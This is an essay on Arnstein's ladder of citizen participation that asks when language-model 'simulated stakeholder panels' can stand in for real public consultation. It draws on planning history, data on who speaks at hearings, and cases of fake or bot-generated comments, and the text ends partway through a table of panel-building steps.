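# Simulated stakeholder panels on Arnstein's ladder of participation: when they can stand in for public input and when they are tokenism

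## Arnstein's ladder and what a simulated panel is

Arnstein's ladder of participation is an eight-rung scale for judging how authorities involve the public in their decisions. It runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and a practice ranks higher the more power it gives the people affected by a decision over the outcome. Sherry Arnstein, an American adviser on urban policy, introduced the ladder in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article for planners, who have used it since to distinguish real involvement from the appearance of it.

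Simulated stakeholder panels are much newer. The organiser of one (the authority, company or party that retains the power to decide) describes a set of people to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to instructions. The organiser then tells the model to answer as each of those people and collects the answers. Such a panel can complete a survey, object to a plan or debate it within minutes, without involving anyone who will live with the decision. How much their absence matters depends on the purpose their participation would have served. Planners and political theorists have argued about that purpose since Arnstein's article, and most of the tests for a simulated panel come from their arguments.

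### The dispute over federal urban programmes

Arnstein worked on participation inside government before she wrote about it. She started as a caseworker in the juvenile courts of Alameda County, California, and later fought segregation as a hospital's director of community relations, according to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*. As a consultant to President Kennedy's committee on juvenile delinquency, she helped set up the first 14 experimental community action projects. At the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, she led a team that campaigned against segregated health care across the South. From 1967 to 1968 she was chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme of the new Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), according to Gaber's (2019) *Building “A Ladder of Citizen Participation”*.

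Two federal programmes had made participation contentious. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 paid for local Community Action Programs and required the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor in them. Private and non-profit organisations ran most of these programmes, and the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities* describes urban mayors growing weary of them. Model Cities, which Congress created in 1966, returned power to city halls. According to Arnstein, all the money went to a local agency through the elected council, the council held a final veto, and HUD asked only that citizens have "clear and direct access" to decision-making. Many mayors took that phrase as permission to keep residents in an advisory role. Residents of poor neighbourhoods, some of whom had had a stronger role under the earlier programme, demanded control.

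Almost everyone in this dispute favoured participation, but they meant incompatible things by it. The American Planning Association, summarising Gaber's research, describes three ideas of participation from the time. In the Ford Foundation's "Gray Areas" project, government made decisions with minimal input from low-income communities. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers wanted an elite group from business, city government and finance to decide on citizens' behalf. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, saw participation as a way to move power and resources to poor communities, and Arnstein's own experience was closest to this view.

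Arnstein defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power." She meant a redistribution of power that lets the "have-nots", the people now excluded from political and economic life, join in deciding how information is shared, what goals and policies to set, where tax money goes, how programmes run and who gets contracts and patronage. By this definition, a procedure that doesn't redistribute power is not participation, however many people attend, and a process that only gives comfortable residents more influence doesn't qualify either. She thought such processes were themselves harmful, because they let powerholders claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefit. She reproduced a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" until the last line, where "they" profit.

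### The eight rungs

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs non-participation. On the first, manipulation, an authority puts people on advisory committees that have no real function, then displays their names as evidence of public support. She identifies manipulation by who advises whom. At the meetings, officials educate and persuade the citizens, never the reverse. On the second, therapy, people may be very busy, but the organiser treats the participants themselves as the problem. For example, tenants meet to discuss how to control their children while evictions and broken windows stay off the agenda. Arnstein was unsure about the order of the two rungs because therapy struck her as both dishonest and arrogant, and in some respects she would have put it at the very bottom.

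Tokenism covers the next three rungs, where people may hear and be heard but cannot ensure that officials heed their views. Informing, the third rung, means telling citizens about their rights, responsibilities and options. Arnstein allows that this can be the most important first step towards legitimate participation, but it is still tokenism if citizens have no way to reply, and it is least useful late in the planning. Consultation, the fourth rung, asks for citizens' views through attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, but doesn't assure them that anybody will take those views into account. Organisers who stop here tend to measure participation by how many people attend, take brochures home and complete questionnaires.

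At placation, the fifth rung, residents have some influence. The authority gives a few hand-picked residents seats on a board, or sets up a citizens' committee that can advise and plan indefinitely. But the powerholders still decide whether a proposal is legitimate or feasible, and they hold the majority in any vote. Arnstein says that how much residents gain depends on the quality of their technical help and on how well the community has organised to press its priorities.

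Citizen power starts at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens and powerholders negotiate and then share planning and decisions through joint boards or committees. Neither side can change the ground rules alone. Arnstein says partnership works best when citizen leaders answer to an organised base, when the group can pay them for their time, and when it can hire and fire its own technicians and lawyers. Delegated power, the seventh rung, gives citizens the dominant say over a plan or programme, through either a clear majority of seats with specified powers or a veto. Officials who want to settle a difference then have to open the bargaining. Under citizen control, the eighth and top rung, residents govern a programme or institution, run its policy and management, and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change either. Its advocates usually had in mind a neighbourhood corporation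 with no intermediary between it and its source of funds. Arnstein says that even this is not absolute control, which no one has, including the President of the United States.

From consultation upwards, none of these tests depends on how well the organiser understands the public. An authority could learn from a survey exactly what every resident wants and still be on the fourth rung, because it has promised nothing about how it will use the results. The same technique can also appear on different rungs. Arnstein's example is hiring poor residents onto a planning staff, which could happen on any of the eight rungs and could serve to co-opt them, placate them or use what they know. Similarly, a survey can inform a joint board's negotiations or give the appearance of public input to a decision that officials have already made.

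### What the ladder leaves out

Arnstein called her typology deliberately provocative and listed several of its faults herself. The real world might need 150 rungs with less distinct lines between them. The ladder also treats the powerless and the powerful as two single blocs, though both contain rival interests and splinter groups. She kept that abstraction because each side mostly did see the other that way. The ladder also omits the obstacles to climbing it, including racism and paternalism among the powerful and, among the powerless, the difficulty of building a representative and accountable citizens' group amid distrust. Her most important qualification is that asking for people's opinions, in the middle of the ladder, "can be a legitimate step toward their full participation", but is a sham if the organiser doesn't combine it with other forms of participation.

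The ladder's origins fit these caveats. Arnstein's published article makes her seem harsher than she did to her colleagues. An earlier version of the ladder, which she circulated at HUD in March 1967, also had eight levels but started at "Inform" and "Consult", without manipulation or therapy. The published ladder also covers only half of her work at the department. According to Gaber, the other half dealt with local governments that took the lead themselves and built long-term partnerships with community groups.

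Collins and Ison (2006), in *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, found the ladder still in use in policing, health planning, development studies and urban policy, and many practitioners treated it as the benchmark. They object, as do most other critics, that it measures only power. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, argue that in health services this focus leaves out the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and overlooks people for whom taking part is itself the goal. A patient with a chronic illness may know things about living with it that the clinic's staff do not, and may want them to use that knowledge without wanting to run the clinic. Tritter and McCallum also point out that some patients do not want to be involved at all.

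A related criticism, from Collins and Ison, is that the ladder makes any process short of citizen control look deficient, even when its participants are content. They add that a ladder implies the problem is fixed and only the distribution of power changes from rung to rung. They worked on the management of water catchments, where no single group can say with confidence what the problem is and participants work it out as they go. They would replace the ladder with "social learning", in which people with different stakes come to understand a situation together and then coordinate their actions. *Jumping off Arnstein's ladder* (2009) extends the argument to climate adaptation, where they think the ladder's dominance has narrowed the purposes that policymakers can imagine for participation.

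The charge about failure is perhaps half right. Arnstein's text leaves room for good consultation. She says one in Denver taught planners that local shops they had dismissed as overpriced were also where residents got credit. Residents' knowledge improved the plan, which is the kind of benefit Tritter and McCallum say the ladder cannot capture. But she did label three of her eight rungs "tokenism", and the diagram is much better known than the qualifications in her text. The critics have shown that the ladder leaves out other questions, but not that it is wrong about who decides.

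An objection that is harder to answer is that control is worth little without resources. Collins and Ison mention Choguill's reworking of the ladder for poor countries, where residents manage everything themselves if the state provides nothing. Choguill puts this self-management on the bottom rung because it is a symptom of neglect. Arnstein's own list of arguments against community control included the risk that it might give have-nots authority without the money they needed to succeed. *From Citizen Control to Co-Production* makes a more radical argument that even the top rung gives a community only partial authority, because it leaves the surrounding differences of political and economic power unchanged.

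The political scientist Archon Fung makes the criticism of the ladder that matters most for simulated panels. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) calls the ladder a useful corrective to naive enthusiasm but "obsolete and defective" as a tool of analysis. Its main defect is that it measures how much influence people have over a decision while also assuming that more influence is better, when an advisory role sometimes suits them better than control. He also thinks that practice has moved beyond the ladder, since organisers now recruit participants by lot and design meetings for deliberation.

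Fung replaces the ladder with a cube that has three axes. The first is who takes part, which ranges from open meetings, through recruitment aimed at people who seldom come and selection by lot, to unpaid and then professional representatives of particular interests. The second is how participants communicate and decide. They may listen, state a preference, develop one through learning and discussion, bargain, or deliberate towards agreement, and at the far end experts settle the matter by technical judgement. The third is authority, which ranges from meetings that only educate those who attend, through influence on public opinion, formal advice and co-governing with officials, to direct power to decide. This third axis is recognisably Arnstein's scale without the bottom rungs or her disapproval of weak participation.

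Fung then matches designs to problems, and his argument partly supports Arnstein. Where officials no longer know what the public thinks, he finds that a well-run discussion among a representative group can repair the gap without any formal power. Where the problem is injustice, because well-connected people have taken control of a budget or a council, he holds that participation helps only if it has direct authority over the decision, because those in charge typically ignore advice. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where neighbourhood assemblies began setting priorities for the capital budget in 1989 and the share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent. Arnstein was writing about places of this second kind, and her ladder fits them well. It is a rather poor fit for a health service asking patients about appointment letters.

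Any scale of participation is likely to face this sort of dispute. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, argues that participation, like justice or freedom, takes its meaning from a wider view of how society should run, and that people who write typologies seldom consider rival views. His examples include Arnstein, Fung, and Tritter and McCallum. More recently, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the ladder to the governance of AI systems and, drawing on earlier research, place the users of those systems at informing or consultation at best.

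### Five jobs of a consultation

If participation serves several purposes, a simulated panel might serve some and not others, so whether it can replace a consultation is a separate question for each purpose. In *Public Participation in Planning* (2000), the planning scholars Judith Innes and David Booher list the reasons people give for involving the public: to learn its preferences, to bring local knowledge into the decision, to be fair to groups whom officials overlook, to make the decision legitimate, and to obey the law. The last can be set aside for now, since it is more a reason to hold a consultation than something a consultation achieves. The other four, together with what Arnstein says about power and what her critics say about learning, can be sorted by what would count as success into five jobs for participation.

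The most familiar purpose of participation is finding out what people think. Public hearings do this badly because they draw mostly the keenest supporters and opponents. Innes and Booher grant that opinion polls and focus groups give officials a more representative and accurate picture, but they also call these methods "pseudo participation", since the citizen is an object of research and never meets the people who decide. Both judgements can be true, because a poll may do this one job very well and do none of the others. A method succeeds at this job when the distribution of opinion it reports matches the real one. But Arnstein noticed that what people ask for depends on what they believe is on offer. Mothers who said in survey after survey that they wanted small playgrounds might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible.

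Finding facts and objections that the organiser missed is a different job, judged by whether the process turned up the problems that were there to find. Fung recalls John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches, and observes that if this is the reason for involving people, they need only complain. Representativeness hardly matters. If one resident correctly reports that the proposed crossing floods every November, that is enough, even if a thousand others have no view on drainage. Much of the case for fairness also rests on finding what was missed, because, as Innes and Booher argue, officials' ordinary procedures are systematically likely to miss the needs of the least advantaged.

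Consultation can also change people's minds through an exchange of views. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced material to read and discuss with one another, and then survey them again to find out what they think after considering the issue. Innes and Booher stress that officials need to learn as much as citizens do, and they criticise most public education campaigns for failing to educate the agency too. Social learning, as Collins and Ison describe it, is the most ambitious form of this exchange. In each case, the result is a change in the actual people who will live with the decision and those who will make it, and a record of the discussion is only evidence of that change.

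Another purpose of public participation is to give affected people standing to consent or object, which means that their yes or no counts as their own and the process has a place for it. Fung defines citizens by this standing rather than by legal nationality. They are the people who can claim a voice in decisions that bind or affect them, so undocumented immigrants with children at a public school are citizens for the purposes of that school. He calls a policy legitimate when people have good reasons to support or obey it. One such reason, available even to those who lost, is that they had the chance to object face to face. Innes and Booher observe that a planner who has held a dozen hearings and let everyone speak can call the outcome democratic, "at least in theory".

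Arnstein cared most about participation's power to constrain the decision. Participation does this when the organiser has to do something it would not have chosen. The sixth, seventh and eighth rungs of her ladder are degrees of this constraint, and so is the stronger half of Fung's scale of authority. Listening alone is not a constraint, because the organiser remains free to ignore what it hears.

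In practice, a form of participation can easily do some of these jobs without the others. A referendum counts opinion and constrains the decision but may change few minds. A single letter of objection can supply a decisive fact while representing only its writer. The jobs can also depend on each other. Fung studied community policing in Chicago, where residents of 280 police beats met the officers who patrolled them. The most active residents put in many hours a month and knew things about particular parks and liquor stores that the police did not. Fung doubts that people would make such sacrifices unless they were confident that something would follow. In Chicago, the police got the facts partly because they had given up some of their power.

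For simulation, the main distinction is between jobs that produce information and jobs that produce a relation between people and an authority. Researchers can test whether a panel reports opinion correctly, or finds the objections that residents would have raised, by comparing its output with what real people say. This comparison cannot establish standing or constraint, because even a panel that predicted every resident's answer without error would not show whether any resident had consented or could have stopped anything. Changing minds belongs partly to both groups, since a model can produce arguments that later persuade somebody, but a change in a persona's view does not change any real person's opinion.

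### Simulating, analysing and mediating

Suppose a town council wants to replace the parking spaces on its high street with a bus lane. It writes 200 personas, which are descriptions of people who might use the street, in proportions that match the census. They include a pharmacist whose customers arrive by car, a student who takes the bus to college, and a 78-year-old widower who drives because he cannot walk far. The council gives the personas to a language model one at a time, tells it to answer as that person, and asks whether they support the scheme and what they would object to. It might then have the model simulate a discussion among twelve of them. At the end, the council has a percentage in favour, a list of objections and a transcript. The 200 personas are a simulated panel. The real people they are meant to represent belong to the affected public and have not heard about the bus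 lane.

Researchers call a simulated panel used purely as an opinion survey a silicon sample. A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's records, survey answers or interview. A twin's answers about the bus lane are still the model's guesses, because the person was answering different questions at an earlier date. Using a twin can nonetheless look like a way of asking that person, since it draws on something they really said.

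AI is also used in consultation without simulating people, and public debate often conflates these uses with simulated panels. For example, the UK government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult, which extracts themes from consultation responses and shows them to officials on a dashboard. According to the UK Government, it was first used on a live consultation, run by the Scottish Government, in February 2025. It has since supported 38 consultations across 10 departments, and the plan is to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Consult might fold a rare objection into a common theme, and an official who never opens the original responses would not notice. But a resident or a court can check the summary against those responses, which real people wrote, whereas the bus-lane panel has no such responses behind it.

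Another use is mediation. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes group members' written opinions and drafts statements that they might all be able to endorse. The members rate and criticise the drafts, and the system revises them. This involves a small element of simulation, because the system predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements before choosing which to show. But the predictions only determine which statements the members see, and the members can still reject those statements.

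Of the three, only the simulated panel can run without the public. If nobody took part, Consult would have no responses to sort and the Habermas Machine would have no disagreement to work on. That independence makes the panel cheap, but it also raises doubts about standing and constraint that don't apply in the same way to the other two, whatever their faults. Using Consult doesn't change a consultation's rung on the ladder, because the organiser makes the same promise as it did when civil servants read the responses by hand.

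It also matters when the council runs its panel and what it does next. It might run the panel in March to learn which questions to put to residents at a meeting in April, and go to that meeting with the widower's problem already on the agenda. If it instead ran the same panel, with identical personas and instructions, and cancelled the meeting, that would be substitution, which is the use of a simulated panel where the organiser would otherwise have asked real people. How much a simulated panel takes away depends on what residents would have got without it. A council that never meant to ask anyone displaces nobody by asking a model, and one whose April meeting would have been two hours of officials presenting slides displaces little.

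## What consultation in planning delivered

Consultation in planning has often given residents very little. For more than half a century, American and British authorities have asked for the public's views through advisory committees, hearings, surveys and, more recently, online forms. Arnstein's article contains some of the earliest evidence of what residents got in return.

### Advisory committees, anti-poverty boards and Model Cities

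Arnstein's clearest cases of manipulation came from urban renewal, the federal programme that paid cities to clear and rebuild districts they considered slums. City housing officials invited members of the local elite to sit on Citizen Advisory Committees. They also set up subcommittees on minority groups, which were supposed to protect the rights of Black residents, whom the programme often displaced. Arnstein writes that both kinds of committee served mostly as letterheads that officials brought out to promote renewal plans. Federal guidelines encouraged this by listing "public relations" and "support" among the committees' functions.

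The Community Action Agencies of the anti-poverty programme involved poorer people, often in much the same way. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council whose members signed a proposal for a $2 million-a-year centre that was supposed to house doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists. Nobody told them that the centre would only refer residents to the same queues at the same agencies across town, or that the building contractor was the mayor's brother-in-law. Once it opened, residents were worse off, because the agencies now turned away anyone without a referral slip. The members had no technical adviser of their own and hadn't known what to ask. Arnstein calls this story almost typical, though she doesn't say where it happened. In another of her cases, in Pennsylvania, a hospital doctor sent a man's baby home and it died hours later. When the man complained to the board of his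 local agency, the board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents and promised that somebody would telephone the hospital.

Public meetings could give residents just as little influence. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 mostly hostile residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning. The residents had played no part in writing the proposal, so the officials asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. Their neighbourhood was half Black and half white, but the city proposed four for the white district and two for the Black one. When Black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical explanation of land costs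 that most of them could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers in the room could see that the budget allowed a fairer split.

Placation in Model Cities took far more of people's time. Each city had a year to write a plan and five years to carry it out. Most of the local agencies created a residents' advisory committee, and almost all of them added about a dozen planning committees on subjects such as health and housing. Some also set up citizens' boards that were called "policy boards" but made no policy. HUD staff who studied the programme in the summer of 1968 found that most agencies had never negotiated the terms of participation with residents. Participants were mainly upwardly mobile working-class people, and seldom unemployed, young or very poor. Some residents attended three to five meetings a week without knowing that they could refuse the city's technical advisers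 or claim babysitting costs.

OSTI, a private firm that the federal anti-poverty office had hired to help residents in the north-east, reported much the same in February 1969. City planners drew up the plans, while residents acted as watchdogs and eventually as a rubber stamp. Where residents were responsible for writing the plan, they had too little time and independent help to propose anything but very traditional programmes.

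Arnstein counted about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities as having reached a significant degree of power-sharing. In all but one of them, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate by threatening to oppose its grant and sending delegations to Washington. Residents gained the dominant say in only a handful of cities, of which she names eight. No Model City reached citizen control, because the elected council always kept final approval.

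These figures are Arnstein's own judgement. She was an insider who wanted residents to have more power, and she doesn't say how much power-sharing she counted as significant. But HUD's study and OSTI's report broadly support her, and neither organisation had an obvious reason to exaggerate the programme's failings. A better reason for caution is that her article leaves out the partnerships led by local governments that Gaber describes, so it may make city governments willing to share power look rarer than they were.

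### Who speaks at planning meetings

Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods with little influence, but ordinary planning meetings tend to attract a different group of people. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) measured the difference. Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston include speakers' names and addresses. The researchers collected planning and zoning board minutes from 97 cities and towns for 2015 to 2017. They coded every public comment on developments of more than one home as supportive, opposed or neutral, noted the reasons given, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

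| | Speakers at hearings | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Share of elections voted in | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Registered Democrats | 32.0% | 31.7% |

The voter file doesn't record who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39 per cent of its population but only 22 per cent of its speakers.

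Opinion at the hearings was even more lopsided, with 63 per cent of comments opposing the proposed housing, 14.6 per cent supporting it and the rest neutral. To estimate what the wider public thought, Einstein and colleagues used a 2010 referendum on Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning for projects that include affordable housing in towns that have little of it. In the towns they studied, 56 per cent of voters chose to keep the law. Even in Cambridge, where 80 per cent did so, only 40 per cent of comments at hearings supported new housing.

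This comparison probably overstates how unrepresentative the speakers were. Voters were judging a general law, whereas speakers were judging a particular building near their homes, and Einstein and colleagues expect many people to support affordable housing in the abstract but oppose the project next door. Some of the 40-point gap might well remain if everyone in town came to the hearing. Einstein and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that supporters stay away because a new building's drawbacks fall on its neighbours while its benefits are spread thinly, and some of the people who would benefit most can't yet afford the town and live elsewhere.

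Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among speakers, neither age nor sex predicted who opposed housing. An official who gave extra weight to the young people and women at a hearing would therefore still misjudge the town's opinion, because the skew comes mainly from who had enough at stake to give up an evening. A simulated panel avoids this skew because the organiser chooses the personas, but for the same reason it can't show which residents cared enough to attend.

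The same unrepresentative meetings were good at producing facts. Almost a quarter of opposing comments mentioned traffic and nearly 15 per cent mentioned flooding, and many cited specific incidents. A woman in Newburyport said that a road she named already flooded and that nobody had assessed the effect on existing homes. An engineer in Andover challenged the developer's traffic counts. One man in Foxborough had paid for his own traffic study, and such studies typically cost thousands of dollars. His wealth made his opinions a poor indication of what the town thought, but it doesn't affect whether his study was right.

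A similar skew appears outside Boston and on topics other than housing. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed over 25,000 city council meetings held in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024, used a language model to identify the speakers, and linked them to voter and property records. Members of the public who spoke were older than registered voters and more likely to be white, male and liberal and to own their homes. More of them came when land use was on the agenda. The gap between speakers and the affected public is probably wider, because registered voters exclude immigrants without citizenship and anyone who never registered.

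Making meetings easier to attend doesn't seem to correct this. Californian cities let people speak remotely during the pandemic and ended this at different times, which allowed Martin and Venugopal to estimate its effect. Fewer people spoke once they had to attend in person, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, apart from some difference in age.

Many residents may not want the mix of participants to change. When de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities, respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents in debates over housing. Telling them how unequal participation was only slightly increased their interest in hearing from a renter. A panel that gave renters their full share of the personas would represent the town more accurately than a hearing, but some residents would think it less fair.

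### What officials did with the answers

Innes and Booher argue that the participation methods American law requires, chiefly hearings, written comments and citizen commissions, do not work. In their account, these methods rarely give officials information that changes what they do, don't convince people that anyone has listened, and don't improve the decision. They can also do harm. Speakers who have a few minutes to make an impression take extreme positions and oppose one another, which leaves officials with statements they can't easily use. Thoughtful people with busy lives see a ritual and stay at home. Tomitsch, Fredericks and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Supported Participatory Workshops*, still report criticism of community engagement as tokenistic and a "checkbox activity".

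The Massachusetts hearings don't fit this account very well. Einstein and colleagues think that opposition there persuades boards and may be contributing to the region's rising housing costs. An affordable-housing lawyer told them that making the process more transparent had made it more exclusive, because the people who controlled it were older and richer than the town as a whole. Opposition is probably more effective there because neighbours of a development can invoke detailed zoning rules, hire experts and extract concessions from the developer, and the board has to rule on the project in any case. The residents in Providence had an equally good argument but no comparable means of pressing it. Hearings may therefore be ignored less often than Innes and Booher suggest, but they seem to give influence to people who already have some.

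A British consultation from 2023 shows more clearly how a government uses the answers it asks for. It covered a plan to ban tobacco sales for life to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 and to set new limits on vaping. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), ministers published the plan on 4 October 2023 and opened the consultation on 12 October. The King's Speech announced on 7 November that they would legislate, while the consultation was still open for responses until 6 December.

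Of those who answered, 63.2 per cent supported the tobacco ban, which the government also intended to introduce, but the two sides differed on some details. More respondents opposed extending flavour restrictions to liquids without nicotine (47.2 per cent) than favoured it (40.9 per cent), but the government said it would seek the power to restrict them anyway. It could reasonably reply that a consultation is not a vote, and that 59.6 per cent had supported regulating vapes without nicotine in answer to a different question. The respondents had no way to dispute which answer should count for more.

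The people with the most at stake hardly took part. The oldest people the tobacco ban would cover were 14 at the time. The government analysed answers from 27,025 individuals, of whom 45 (0.2 per cent) were aged 13 or 14, an age group that makes up 2.4 per cent of the population.

### Fake and machine-written comments

An open invitation to comment also lets one person or company pose as many people. In the largest known case, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021, long after the commission had repealed the rule, that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, using the names of real people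 who had not agreed to them. A single college student had submitted 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

The British vaping consultation had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The government received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, because it judged that automated programs had sent them. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Theirs was the first peer-reviewed study to document automated interference on this scale in an official health consultation, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

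According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the fake responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9 per cent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore calculate that if officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent would have appeared to oppose such restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions and 69 per cent supported an outright ban, which the government adopted.

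The health department said that the suspect responses had not followed the path a person would take when filling in the form by hand, and that they often arrived as rapid duplicates from a few internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore could not check this because the department refused their request for the underlying metadata, and they could not establish who had sent the responses. *The Guardian* called them AI bots, but the paper does not, and a simple script is enough to tick three boxes 90,000 times. The department's controls do seem to have worked, as it says, but the attack was crude, and Maani fears that officials will find the next ones harder to catch.

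Language models remove the most obvious sign of fake comments, which is repeated text. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution regulator for much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas appliances after about 20,000 emails arrived. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that journalists, campaigners and officials concluded in spring 2026 that an AI platform may have helped generate the emails. The district contacted about 175 of the supposed senders to ask whether the comments were theirs. Only five replied, and three of them said no. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and the district has not concluded that AI wrote them. Nobody has shown that the emails changed a board member's vote, though many people involved believe they did.

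Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, describes how the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write planning objections to Heaven, a London nightclub, from neighbours he had made up. An unpaid lawyer on the case grew suspicious of the letters, and the police traced them through an internet address. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay £111. His method amounted to a small simulated panel, since he described some neighbours and had a model write what they might object to. His offence was presenting them as real, and a council would mislead its planning committee in the same way if it passed on a panel's objections without labelling them as simulated.

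Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, thinks the harm goes beyond deception. Commenting used to take some effort, so officials could roughly judge how much the public cared by how many people commented. AI can reduce that effort to nothing. In February 2026 Cabaldon introduced a bill, SB 1159, that would let public agencies disregard AI-generated comments and would specify that a "member of the public" does not include an AI system. The argument about effort also applies to panels that everyone knows are simulated. If 60 of a council's 200 personas object to a bus lane, that may be a fair estimate of how many residents dislike it, but it doesn't show how much those residents care, because objecting takes a persona no effort.

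Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier to bots, which can flood consultations with fake comments, is also a barrier to real people. Suspicion of bots can also become an excuse for not listening to the public. A column in *The Critic* recounts how a campaigner urged the European Commission to disregard a consultation on taxing vapes because bots had supposedly flooded it. Journalists at a website sympathetic to vaping then analysed the published responses and found no sign of bots. Neither side was neutral, but the episode suggests how easily people could cast doubt on public responses they dislike.

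### How some residents gained power

Residents sometimes got much more than a hearing, as in Arnstein's account of Philadelphia. The city wrote a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and presented it to community leaders for their endorsement at a hastily called meeting. The leaders protested that nobody had consulted them. A spokesman threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against the application unless the city gave them a couple of weeks to review it, and officials agreed. At the next meeting, the residents handed over a new section on participation that replaced their advisory role with shared power, and the city included it word for word.

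Under the new terms, the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, one short of a majority. Its power came largely from other parts of the agreement. The city could not send any plan to the elected council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its own community organisers and planners and to give residents $7 for each meeting they attended. It used this position to propose a land bank and an experimental income scheme for 900 poor families, neither of which sounds like the traditional programmes that OSTI found elsewhere.

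New Haven went further, partly because the meeting with the show of hands made residents suspicious. Arnstein says that this suspicion, after a long history of similar exercises, led them to demand control. The Hill neighbourhood formed a corporation that took over writing the whole plan. It had $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats on the board.

This kind of power was not secure. In 1969 HUD and the city of Philadelphia cut back the Area Wide Council's role without its participation. The organisation sued, and in *North City Area-Wide Council v. Romney* (1970) a federal appeals court held that residents should have had a part in such a basic change. Porto Alegre's participatory budget also depended on politicians' willingness to keep it going. Fung credits it with extending running water to nearly every neighbourhood. Its assemblies ranked local needs and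 elected delegates to a citywide budget council, and the Workers' Party, which won city hall in 1988, built the capital budget around their priorities. By law the elected authorities still made the final decision, and the process weakened after the party lost the mayoralty in 2004.

In each of these cities, residents had something the authority needed. Philadelphia's officials wanted a federal grant, and an organised neighbourhood could have embarrassed them in front of the department that awarded it. In Porto Alegre, the governing party needed the assemblies' support for a new way of running the city. Residents also had a body that met regularly and would notice if the authority broke a promise.

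### What a simulated panel has to improve on

Planning hearings and open comment forms are poor ways to find out what people think. In the Massachusetts towns, about 15 per cent of comments supported new housing, while 56 per cent of voters supported the affordable housing law. Even allowing for the difference between the two questions, a simulated panel could be wrong by ten points and still give a better picture of the town than its hearings did. But where an organiser can afford a survey of a random sample, the panel should be compared with that instead, because the survey corrects the same skew by asking real people. A panel is less likely to match hearings at finding facts, since it has no information that a particular road in Newburyport floods unless somebody has already written it down.

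Simulation could also save residents time when a council is not going to act on their answers. Arnstein found residents of poor neighbourhoods so tired of surveys that some were demanding a fee. One woman told her that "nothing ever happens with those damned questions" and that answering them kept her from doing her washing.

The case for simulation is much weaker where residents already knew what was wrong and could not get it changed. Officials in Providence heard a clear and correct objection to their playgrounds from residents in person, so a more accurate account of local opinion would not have helped. Philadelphia's residents got their agreement by threatening to protest, which simulated personas can't do. If the city could have shown federal officials a simulated neighbourhood that supported its application, it might have found that threat easier to ignore.

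## How a simulated panel is built and who controls each step

Officials in Philadelphia could decide when to call a meeting about their Model Cities application, but not what residents would say. The organiser of a simulated panel has far more control, because they decide who is on the panel, what the personas know about the proposal and how to count their answers, and can run the panel again if they dislike the result.

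Building a panel takes about seven steps, although organisers sometimes merge them. For the council with the bus lane, they would look like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the council alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing stakeholders | Ideas about whom the bus lane affects | A list of groups, with a number of personas for each | Whom to leave out |
| Sourcing attributes | Census tables, life stories, interviews or past survey answers | A description of each persona | Which facts about a person matter |
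| Writing the prompt | The descriptions, some background and instructions | The text that the model receives | What the personas know about the scheme |
| Choosing the model | The available models and their settings | One program that answers for everybody | Which model to use and how many times to run it |
| Framing the question | The proposal | A question and a range of possible answers | Which alternatives are open |
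| Setting the discussion format | The personas' first answers | A transcript, or just a report of a discussion | Who responds to whom, and when to stop |
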